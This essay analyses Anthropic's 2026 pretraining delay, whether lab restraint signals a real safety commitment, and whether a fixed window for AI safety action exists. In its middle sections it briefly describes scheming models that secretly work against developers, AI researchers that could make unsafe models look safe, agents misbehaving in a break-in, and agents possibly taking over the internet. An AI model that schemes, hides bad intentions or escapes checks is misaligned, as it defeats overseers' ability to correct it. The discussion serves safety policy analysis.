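On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Pretraining of its next model would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, called the delay the newly listed company's first major public decision of this kind. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay, and said it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

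The delay concerns a model that Anthropic hasn't yet trained, though some reports described it as a delayed release. Anthropic's current models stay on sale, so the delay shouldn't start to reduce revenue for months. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had separately postponed some launches while it improved its classifiers for detecting misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model during further tests.

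The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. They are only about 2% of its employees, but they include several senior leaders and come from the teams that keep it competitive.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" to research greater capabilities. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require, which suggests how long the company is willing to wait when its competitors don't have to.

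*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress now equals about three months of progress in 2025. But Rojas noted that Anthropic hasn't paused its smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

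One LessWrong reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining it anyway. This is possible, and no outsider has confirmed when the postponed run was originally due to start. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The listing is another reason to believe Amodei, because shareholders could sue the company for fraud if he lied about something so important. METR's staff inside Anthropic might also be able to verify the pause.

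Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) put the increase in the company's value at $190 billion and suggested that investors had welcomed the safety measures.

Investors had other reasons to buy. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, after days of rumours about a breakthrough. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) considered this news especially important. The shares had also fallen below the offer price a week earlier, which attracted bargain hunters, and Alphabet rose 7.4% without delaying anything. If investors thought the delay reduced Anthropic's value by 2%, a rise of nearly 16% would have hidden that loss. The price jump shows only that this delay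 didn't frighten investors enough to outweigh the good news, not that they reward caution.

### Other explanations for restraint

Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that events sometimes force its decisions. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit Mowshowitz's description better than Amodei's.

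| Decision | Ownership at the time | Likely cost | Outside confirmation | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses military terms, February | Private | Up to $200 million in contract revenue; billions in all, by its own account | Court records | Goodwill among customers and recruits |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April | Private | Several months of wider sales | None for the lost sales | Publicity, limited computing power, fear of blame |
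| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Private | Two weeks | The break-in, but not the extent of the pause | Repairing its security and reputation |
| OpenAI postpones its listing, September | Private | Later access to perhaps $60 billion | Plain to see | Poor market for new shares |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Listed | Six weeks, partly recovered | None so far | A natural gap between models; influence on new laws |

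A safety delay hurts a leading lab less than one that is behind. If Anthropic is three months ahead of the next lab, a six-week delay halves its lead but keeps it in front. A lab three months behind would fall four and a half months behind, and could lose customers, staff and funding. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay, and that Chinese labs were falling further behind. If so, Anthropic may have lost almost none of its lead.

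Embarrassment explains OpenAI's pause very well but Anthropic's delay less well. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, but Anthropic was losing the support of people who had once trusted it. Nolan reported that, days before the listing, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading. A delay is a good way to answer such critics. Caution prompted by criticism can still be real, but it may not last once public attention moves on.

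Anthropic may also have timed its announcement with investors in mind. The training run was due in November, so the company may already have decided to postpone it when it sold its shares. Amodei wrote only that the decision was recent. Waiting until after the sale to announce the delay would have kept possibly unwelcome news from buyers, although they are unlikely to feel cheated because the share price later rose. Amodei was also addressing lawmakers, since he published the delay alongside proposals for legislation, and Democratic leaders have promised to make AI regulation a priority in the new Congress.

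The public record is also lopsided. Companies announce their own restraint, while reports of rushed testing usually come from unhappy staff or outside researchers. Some hurried launches and some decisions to wait have surely stayed secret.

Restraint that costs a lab little is weak evidence that the lab puts safety first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab really puts safety first. If such a lab would make a cheap delay 90% of the time, and a purely commercial lab would do so 60% of the time, seeing the delay should raise that estimate only to 60%. For a very costly delay, the figures might be 50% and 5%, which would raise the estimate to 91%. Several cheap delays by the same lab could add up to strong evidence if they were independent. But OpenAI's pause, its postponed listing and Anthropic's delay all came during or after the same summer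 of break-ins and public alarm, so they may not have been independent.

### What would settle the question

A long delay by a listed company that is losing ground would be much stronger evidence. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical case close to this, in which Anthropic's safety researchers find that it shouldn't deploy its newest model or finish training the next one. The company pauses and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, or $84 billion over six weeks. Its managers are under enormous pressure and probably try the cheapest fixes first. But even in this scenario, Anthropic starts with a two-month lead and promises to wait only until that lead is gone.

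Decisive evidence that safety efforts can withstand commercial pressure would come from a listed lab that had fallen behind and still withheld a finished model that could win back its customers. The lab would hold the model back for three months or more because of its own test results, without a public accident forcing it to, and would keep waiting as its share price fell. Outside evaluators would confirm that the danger was serious and that the company had not carried on under another name. If a listed lab in the same position released the model over its safety staff's written objections, that would be equally strong evidence that commercial pressure erodes safety efforts.

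Alphabet and Meta could face this choice too, but their advertising profits would cushion the loss, so Anthropic would be the better test. Anthropic may face a milder version of the choice in January. If a rival has overtaken it by then and its security work is unfinished, it will lose far more by extending the delay than it did by announcing it.

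## Whether there is a fixed window for action

In an essay posted on LessWrong on 5 March 2026, Dempsey argues that safety measures will become permanently impossible if they aren't part of how the labs do business within twelve months. His deadline, 5 March 2027, falls about two months after Anthropic's January 2027 decision about extending its delay. People who talk about a "window" for AI safety can mean several things, most of which don't involve a final date.

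### Three meanings of "window"

A window for action can mean a deadline after which nobody can act. Anyone who claims that such a deadline exists should be able to explain why the chance to act could not be regained, and to show that people in similar situations tried after the date and failed. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be a deadline in this sense, but it is much less obvious that a stock-market listing would be.

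"Window" can also mean a period when acting is easier. A lab with 50 employees can decide in one meeting that every training run needs a safety check, while a lab with 5,000 has to rebuild its tools and persuade a dozen departments. The best evidence for such a period would be a comparison showing that companies that adopted a measure late needed more effort than those that adopted it early. Acting late would still be possible and might be worth the effort.

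The opportunity to act may instead recur. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described "policy windows", short periods when the public is worried about a problem, somebody has a solution ready and politicians want to act. After one closes, an accident or an election can open another. Laws that cluster after shocks, with long gaps between clusters, would be evidence for this pattern.

If people face a deadline, they should push through even flawed measures before it passes. If this is instead a period when action is easier than usual, they should hurry only with the measures that are becoming harder to take. If opportunities to act recur, they should draft laws and design tests now so that they are ready for the next one.

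### Charters and founding habits

A company can change its charter most easily while it has few owners. Under Delaware law, the board proposes an amendment and the shareholders approve it. A handful of private investors can sign their approval in an afternoon, whereas a listed company usually has to send documents to every shareholder and hold a vote. People who bought the shares for profit may also see no reason to add restrictions.

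Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 with a private certificate for socially responsible companies. To keep the certificate, it had to become a public benefit corporation. In 2017, an activist investor demanded lower costs, the board replaced the chief executive, and Etsy gave up the certificate instead of converting. But shareholders of Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, voted to make it a public benefit corporation in 2021, more than seven years after it went public. Delaware had made this easier a few months earlier by lowering the required vote from two-thirds to a simple majority.

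Two companies are too few to show how often listed companies make such changes, but Veeva's case shows that they can. The months before a listing may even be a bad time to strengthen a charter, because the company is trying to attract buyers for its shares. Jesse Fried predicted that OpenAI might ask to loosen its agreement with the attorneys general during that period.

A lab's habits may be harder to change than its charter. In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep many features from the time of their founding because tradition, vested interests and ideology protect those features. Researchers call this imprinting. If it applies to safety, a lab that starts out careful should tend to stay careful, and a careless one should be hard to reform.

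*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) tested part of this idea on young technology companies in Silicon Valley. The researchers asked founders what model they had originally had in mind for the company, and asked later chief executives what model they currently followed. The answers differed mainly in how the company selected staff, kept them and controlled their work. The researchers then tracked the companies until 2001. Among 154 companies, those that changed the founders' model were more likely to fail. Among 42 that went public during the study, those that changed it grew more slowly in market value. Hiring an outsider as chief executive also slowed growth, but had no appreciable effect on failure. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* (Hsu, Baron and colleagues), an article on the same research, put the risk of failure at three times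 as high for companies that changed their model.

The change may not have caused all those failures, because companies already in trouble had reason to change. Stanford GSB (2007) reported that some start-ups had replaced a looser model with tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. That supports Dempsey's view that investors can alter a company's character. But the study measured how companies managed their employees, and nobody has shown that a commitment to safety persists in the same way. Even the general theory is unsettled. *What's Past Is Prologue*, a review of 119 imprinting studies, said that researchers' understanding of what imprinting is and how it works had become blurred.

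Imprinting also fits poorly with Dempsey's date, because OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so their formative years ended well before 2026. If founding habits last, Anthropic's should survive its listing, and if they don't, adding new ones in the final months before a listing wouldn't achieve much either.

### How long the technical work takes

Each safety measure has its own window for action, because some take much longer to build than others and a lab has to finish each one before the danger arrives. If strong security takes three years to build, and AI able to replace top researchers arrives at the end of 2027, a lab had to start by the end of 2024. A measure that takes three months could start as late as the end of September 2027.

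Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked what a lab should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He considered two things essential. The lab must protect its models well enough to stop most theft attempts by leading state hackers. It must also ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers, or at least could not succeed if it were. The lab could then use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, before building anything more powerful.

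Hobbhahn's highest priorities are security, detailed monitoring, methods for getting useful work from a model that might be scheming, and better tests for scheming. He also wants labs to keep building models that reason in words people can read, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use. This is a good example of a measure that is easier to take early. Labs could keep readable reasoning at modest cost while their models already have it, but returning to it would be harder after the whole industry had adopted a faster design without it.

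Hobbhahn warned that some security measures might take a few years to develop and might not feel urgent yet, so they would exist only if labs acted early. These lead times are a better reason to hurry than an approaching stock market listing. But they can shrink, and Hobbhahn also recommended an essay arguing that powerful AI might make computer security radically easier.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described a different window in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought existing models were mostly well aligned, but that aligning them was the easy part, because people could still read and judge what a model had done. He expected harder problems once models did work too complex for people to check, or became good at hiding bad intentions. He was most worried about training on long tasks such as running a business, which reward a model for gathering money and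 influence. His plan was to get as far as possible before meeting these problems, then use the best trustworthy models to help solve them.

The window is the period when models are capable enough to help but still simple enough to check. Hubinger gave four reasons why people can't just wait for it.

- Automation will be gradual, so the research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive.
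- Making the AI researcher trustworthy might itself require solving some of those problems.
- People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask of the AI or how to judge its answers.
- A lab in a race might not have enough time to do everything at the end.

The period could also be shorter than it looks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that even honest AI researchers could make an unsafe model look safe. A lab can also lose control of a model that people are able to check, if nobody checks it in time. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators could recognise the agents' misbehaviour, so it still belonged to Hubinger's easier category, but California alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of it.

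Recursive self-improvement could close Hubinger's window quickly. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it had begun across the industry. He feared that within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period begins almost exactly when Dempsey's year ends, but the timing is a coincidence, since Amodei was estimating when a danger might arrive and Dempsey when shareholders might take charge.

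Labs can lengthen the window, but small delays may not help much. Lifland reported that, in his group's forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. Hubinger's suggestions may do more. They include tools for looking inside models and safeguards that limit what an untrustworthy model can do. Both would let people safely use AIs as researchers for longer.

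The most convincing argument for a real deadline is that people could lose the ability to check AI. This argument would apply equally to a private lab, a publicly traded one or a government project.

### Safety rules that came after a listing

A listing can also make protections harder to remove. Since Anthropic listed, any one of its seven founders can apparently stop its trust from being ended, and shareholders can sue if the company misled them about safety. Primack suggested in September that Anthropic might see the public alarm as strengthening its case for listing, since it could argue that a public company's transparency improves safety. That argument serves Anthropic's interests, but the company did publish its trust agreement as part of the listing.

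Governments have often imposed major rules on industries long after their companies went public. In each of the following American cases, the main companies involved already had public shareholders.

| Shock | Law that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958, which created the agency now called the FAA | 26 months |
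| The energy company Enron goes bankrupt after accounting fraud, December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, July 2002, which tightened auditing and made executives certify accounts | 8 months |
| The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapses, September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act, July 2010, which strengthened supervision of large banks | 22 months |
| First Boeing 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 2020, which tightened oversight of manufacturers | 26 months |

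These cases show that regulation is possible even when companies have public shareholders. They aren't evidence that a shock usually produces a good law, because the table leaves out the shocks that produced little. In 2017, for example, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, and Congress still hasn't passed a general data security law. Support for regulation can also fade after a shock. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed five years later, had about $210 billion, which put it below the new threshold.

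American politics has changed in a similar way since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In February, Anthropic complained of a climate hostile to regulation. Since July, California has sued OpenAI, and the White House has announced its safety accord and, as Amodei noted, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Congress has passed nothing comparable to the laws in the table, so the opening has mostly produced promises so far.

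A commenter on Hobbhahn's plan pointed out that it assumed governments wouldn't react in time. The commenter thought governments were much harder to predict, and mentioned how quickly the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act. Events since July support the commenter, at least about how suddenly officials can become interested.

They may still be too slow. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. At the speeds in the table, a federal law responding to the July disclosure would arrive between March 2027 and September 2028. If Amodei is right about how soon agents could take over the internet, only a law passed at the fastest of those speeds would come in time. Reform after a disaster is also possible only if the disaster leaves people able to carry it out.

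A later opportunity to act can also be more useful than an earlier one. Amodei thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and says researchers can learn far more from today's models. The company he runs benefited from not slowing down in 2023, but his argument is reasonable for alignment research. It is weaker for security and legislation, which could have benefited from the extra years.

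### The forecast after nine months

Dempsey's forecast has four main parts, and by 5 December 2026 he had been clearly right about one of them.

He correctly predicted a listing within a year. Anthropic listed after eight and a half months, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed even sooner. But in March many people already expected a listing, so this correct prediction only weakly supports the rest of his theory.

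OpenAI has not decided when to list, but it is still on course to meet Dempsey's forecast. He expected both companies to list within 6 to 18 months, which gives OpenAI until September 2027. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September, Altman gave safety as the reason for the delay and told Fortune that the timing would also depend on "what the moment is like in society with this technology". Garfinkle (2026) noted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that investors had put more than $180 billion into the company and were still waiting for a way to cash out.

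OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September, it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. OpenAI won't have a daily share price until it lists, but it still needs to please investors.

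Dempsey's prediction that safety commitments would weaken further was half right. In April, *Have we already lost?* (2026) noted that many companies' policies didn't mention withdrawing a dangerous model, and said xAI had plausibly already violated its own policy. Meta's new framework that month seemed to retreat from pausing, and OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team in August. But the most important retreat, Anthropic's, happened before Dempsey wrote, and since September the company has added embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait and a training delay. Dempsey did not predict that a lab would add safety measures in the weeks around its listing. However, these measures are all voluntary, and he expected voluntary measures to decay over several quarters under public shareholders, which Anthropic has had for 16 days.

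It is too early to judge whether the window closes permanently, because the twelve months aren't over. Even after March 2027, the claim will be easier to refute than to confirm. One important safety measure that a listed lab adopts and keeps would refute it, while a year without any would be consistent with both a permanently closed window and a quiet period between openings. A fair test would also require people to keep trying after the deadline, and those who believed Dempsey would have little reason to do so.

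His separate estimate that safety staff would stay scarce for 12 to 18 months can't be judged yet either, because that period ends between March and September 2027.

### Which levers could close

The ways of influencing a lab could close at different times and for different reasons. In the table, one counts as "reopened" if people used it successfully after it had seemed closed or had fallen out of use.

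| Lever | What could close it | State in December 2026 | Has it ever reopened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charters and trusts | Founders or shareholders who oppose changes | Anthropic's set for its listing; OpenAI's may change before its own | Yes, elsewhere: Veeva added a public purpose after listing |
| Staff pressure | AI that can replace the most valuable researchers | Open, but weaker at Google than in 2018 | Partly: protests helped change OpenAI's Pentagon contract in March |
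| Companies' own safety policies | Rivals that ignore theirs | Open; companies are adding disclosure and dropping promises to pause | Partly: Anthropic has added measures, but not its old promise |
| Outside evaluators | A lab that ends their access | Working at Anthropic, without legal backing | Too new to tell |
| Customer contracts and insurance | Too few rival suppliers; insurers that exclude AI | Open, and little used for catastrophic risks | Yes: customers can renegotiate at renewal |
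| National and state law | Federal pre-emption; successful lobbying | State laws in force; federal proposals only | Yes, repeatedly, in aviation and finance |
| Agreement between the US and China | A breakdown in relations; a belief that one side can win outright | Steps towards an incident hotline | Yes, for nuclear weapons, after the Cuban missile crisis |
| People's ability to check AI | Models that are too capable or too deceptive | Still open, but narrowing | No precedent |

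Most of these options have reopened in at least one case, which is evidence against a single deadline for all of them. But several of the cases come from other industries, where people had decades to try again.

The levers also depend on one another. A new law could restore evaluators' access after a lab ended it, and staff who still have some influence could help pass that law. If people lost the ability to check AI, nearly all the other levers would be damaged, because evaluators, regulators and judges would no longer know whether a company's models were safe. An international agreement to stop training might still work, since governments could count chips without understanding the models that run on them.

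### The cost of a wrong guess

People who assume they will get more chances to act may act too late. By then, someone may have stolen a model that nobody can take back, or researchers may no longer understand an AI well enough to correct it. Waiting for a better law is also risky, because the next shock that might prompt one could be the catastrophe itself.

Acting too early can lock in bad rules. The 1957 law that limits the nuclear industry's liability was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. Early rules can also miss the main danger. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared, which was easy only because the act hadn't passed yet.

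Suppose lawmakers can either pass a rough rule today, worth 6 points, or wait a year to pass a good one, worth 10. If the window closes during that year, they pass nothing. If the probability of that is *q*, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) on average, so it is the better choice only if *q* is below 40%.

That assumes nobody can ever improve the rough rule. If lawmakers who pass it today have a 50% chance of upgrading it next year if the window is still open, acting now is worth 6 + 2 × (1 − *q*), and waiting is better only if *q* is below 25%. If they are certain to upgrade it whenever the window stays open, waiting is never better. Rules that are easy to revise, such as a requirement to admit evaluators, are therefore worth adopting even if the window is unlikely to close. The case for waiting is stronger for detailed technical thresholds, which become outdated quickly and which companies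 may build their whole compliance system around.

Announcing a false deadline also does harm. If March 2027 passes and Anthropic is still delaying models and admitting evaluators, opponents of regulation will be able to quote Dempsey's essay against later warnings, including correct ones. Supporters may give up because they believe that nothing they do after the deadline can matter. Dempsey softened the twelve-month figure only in the comments and left it in the title.
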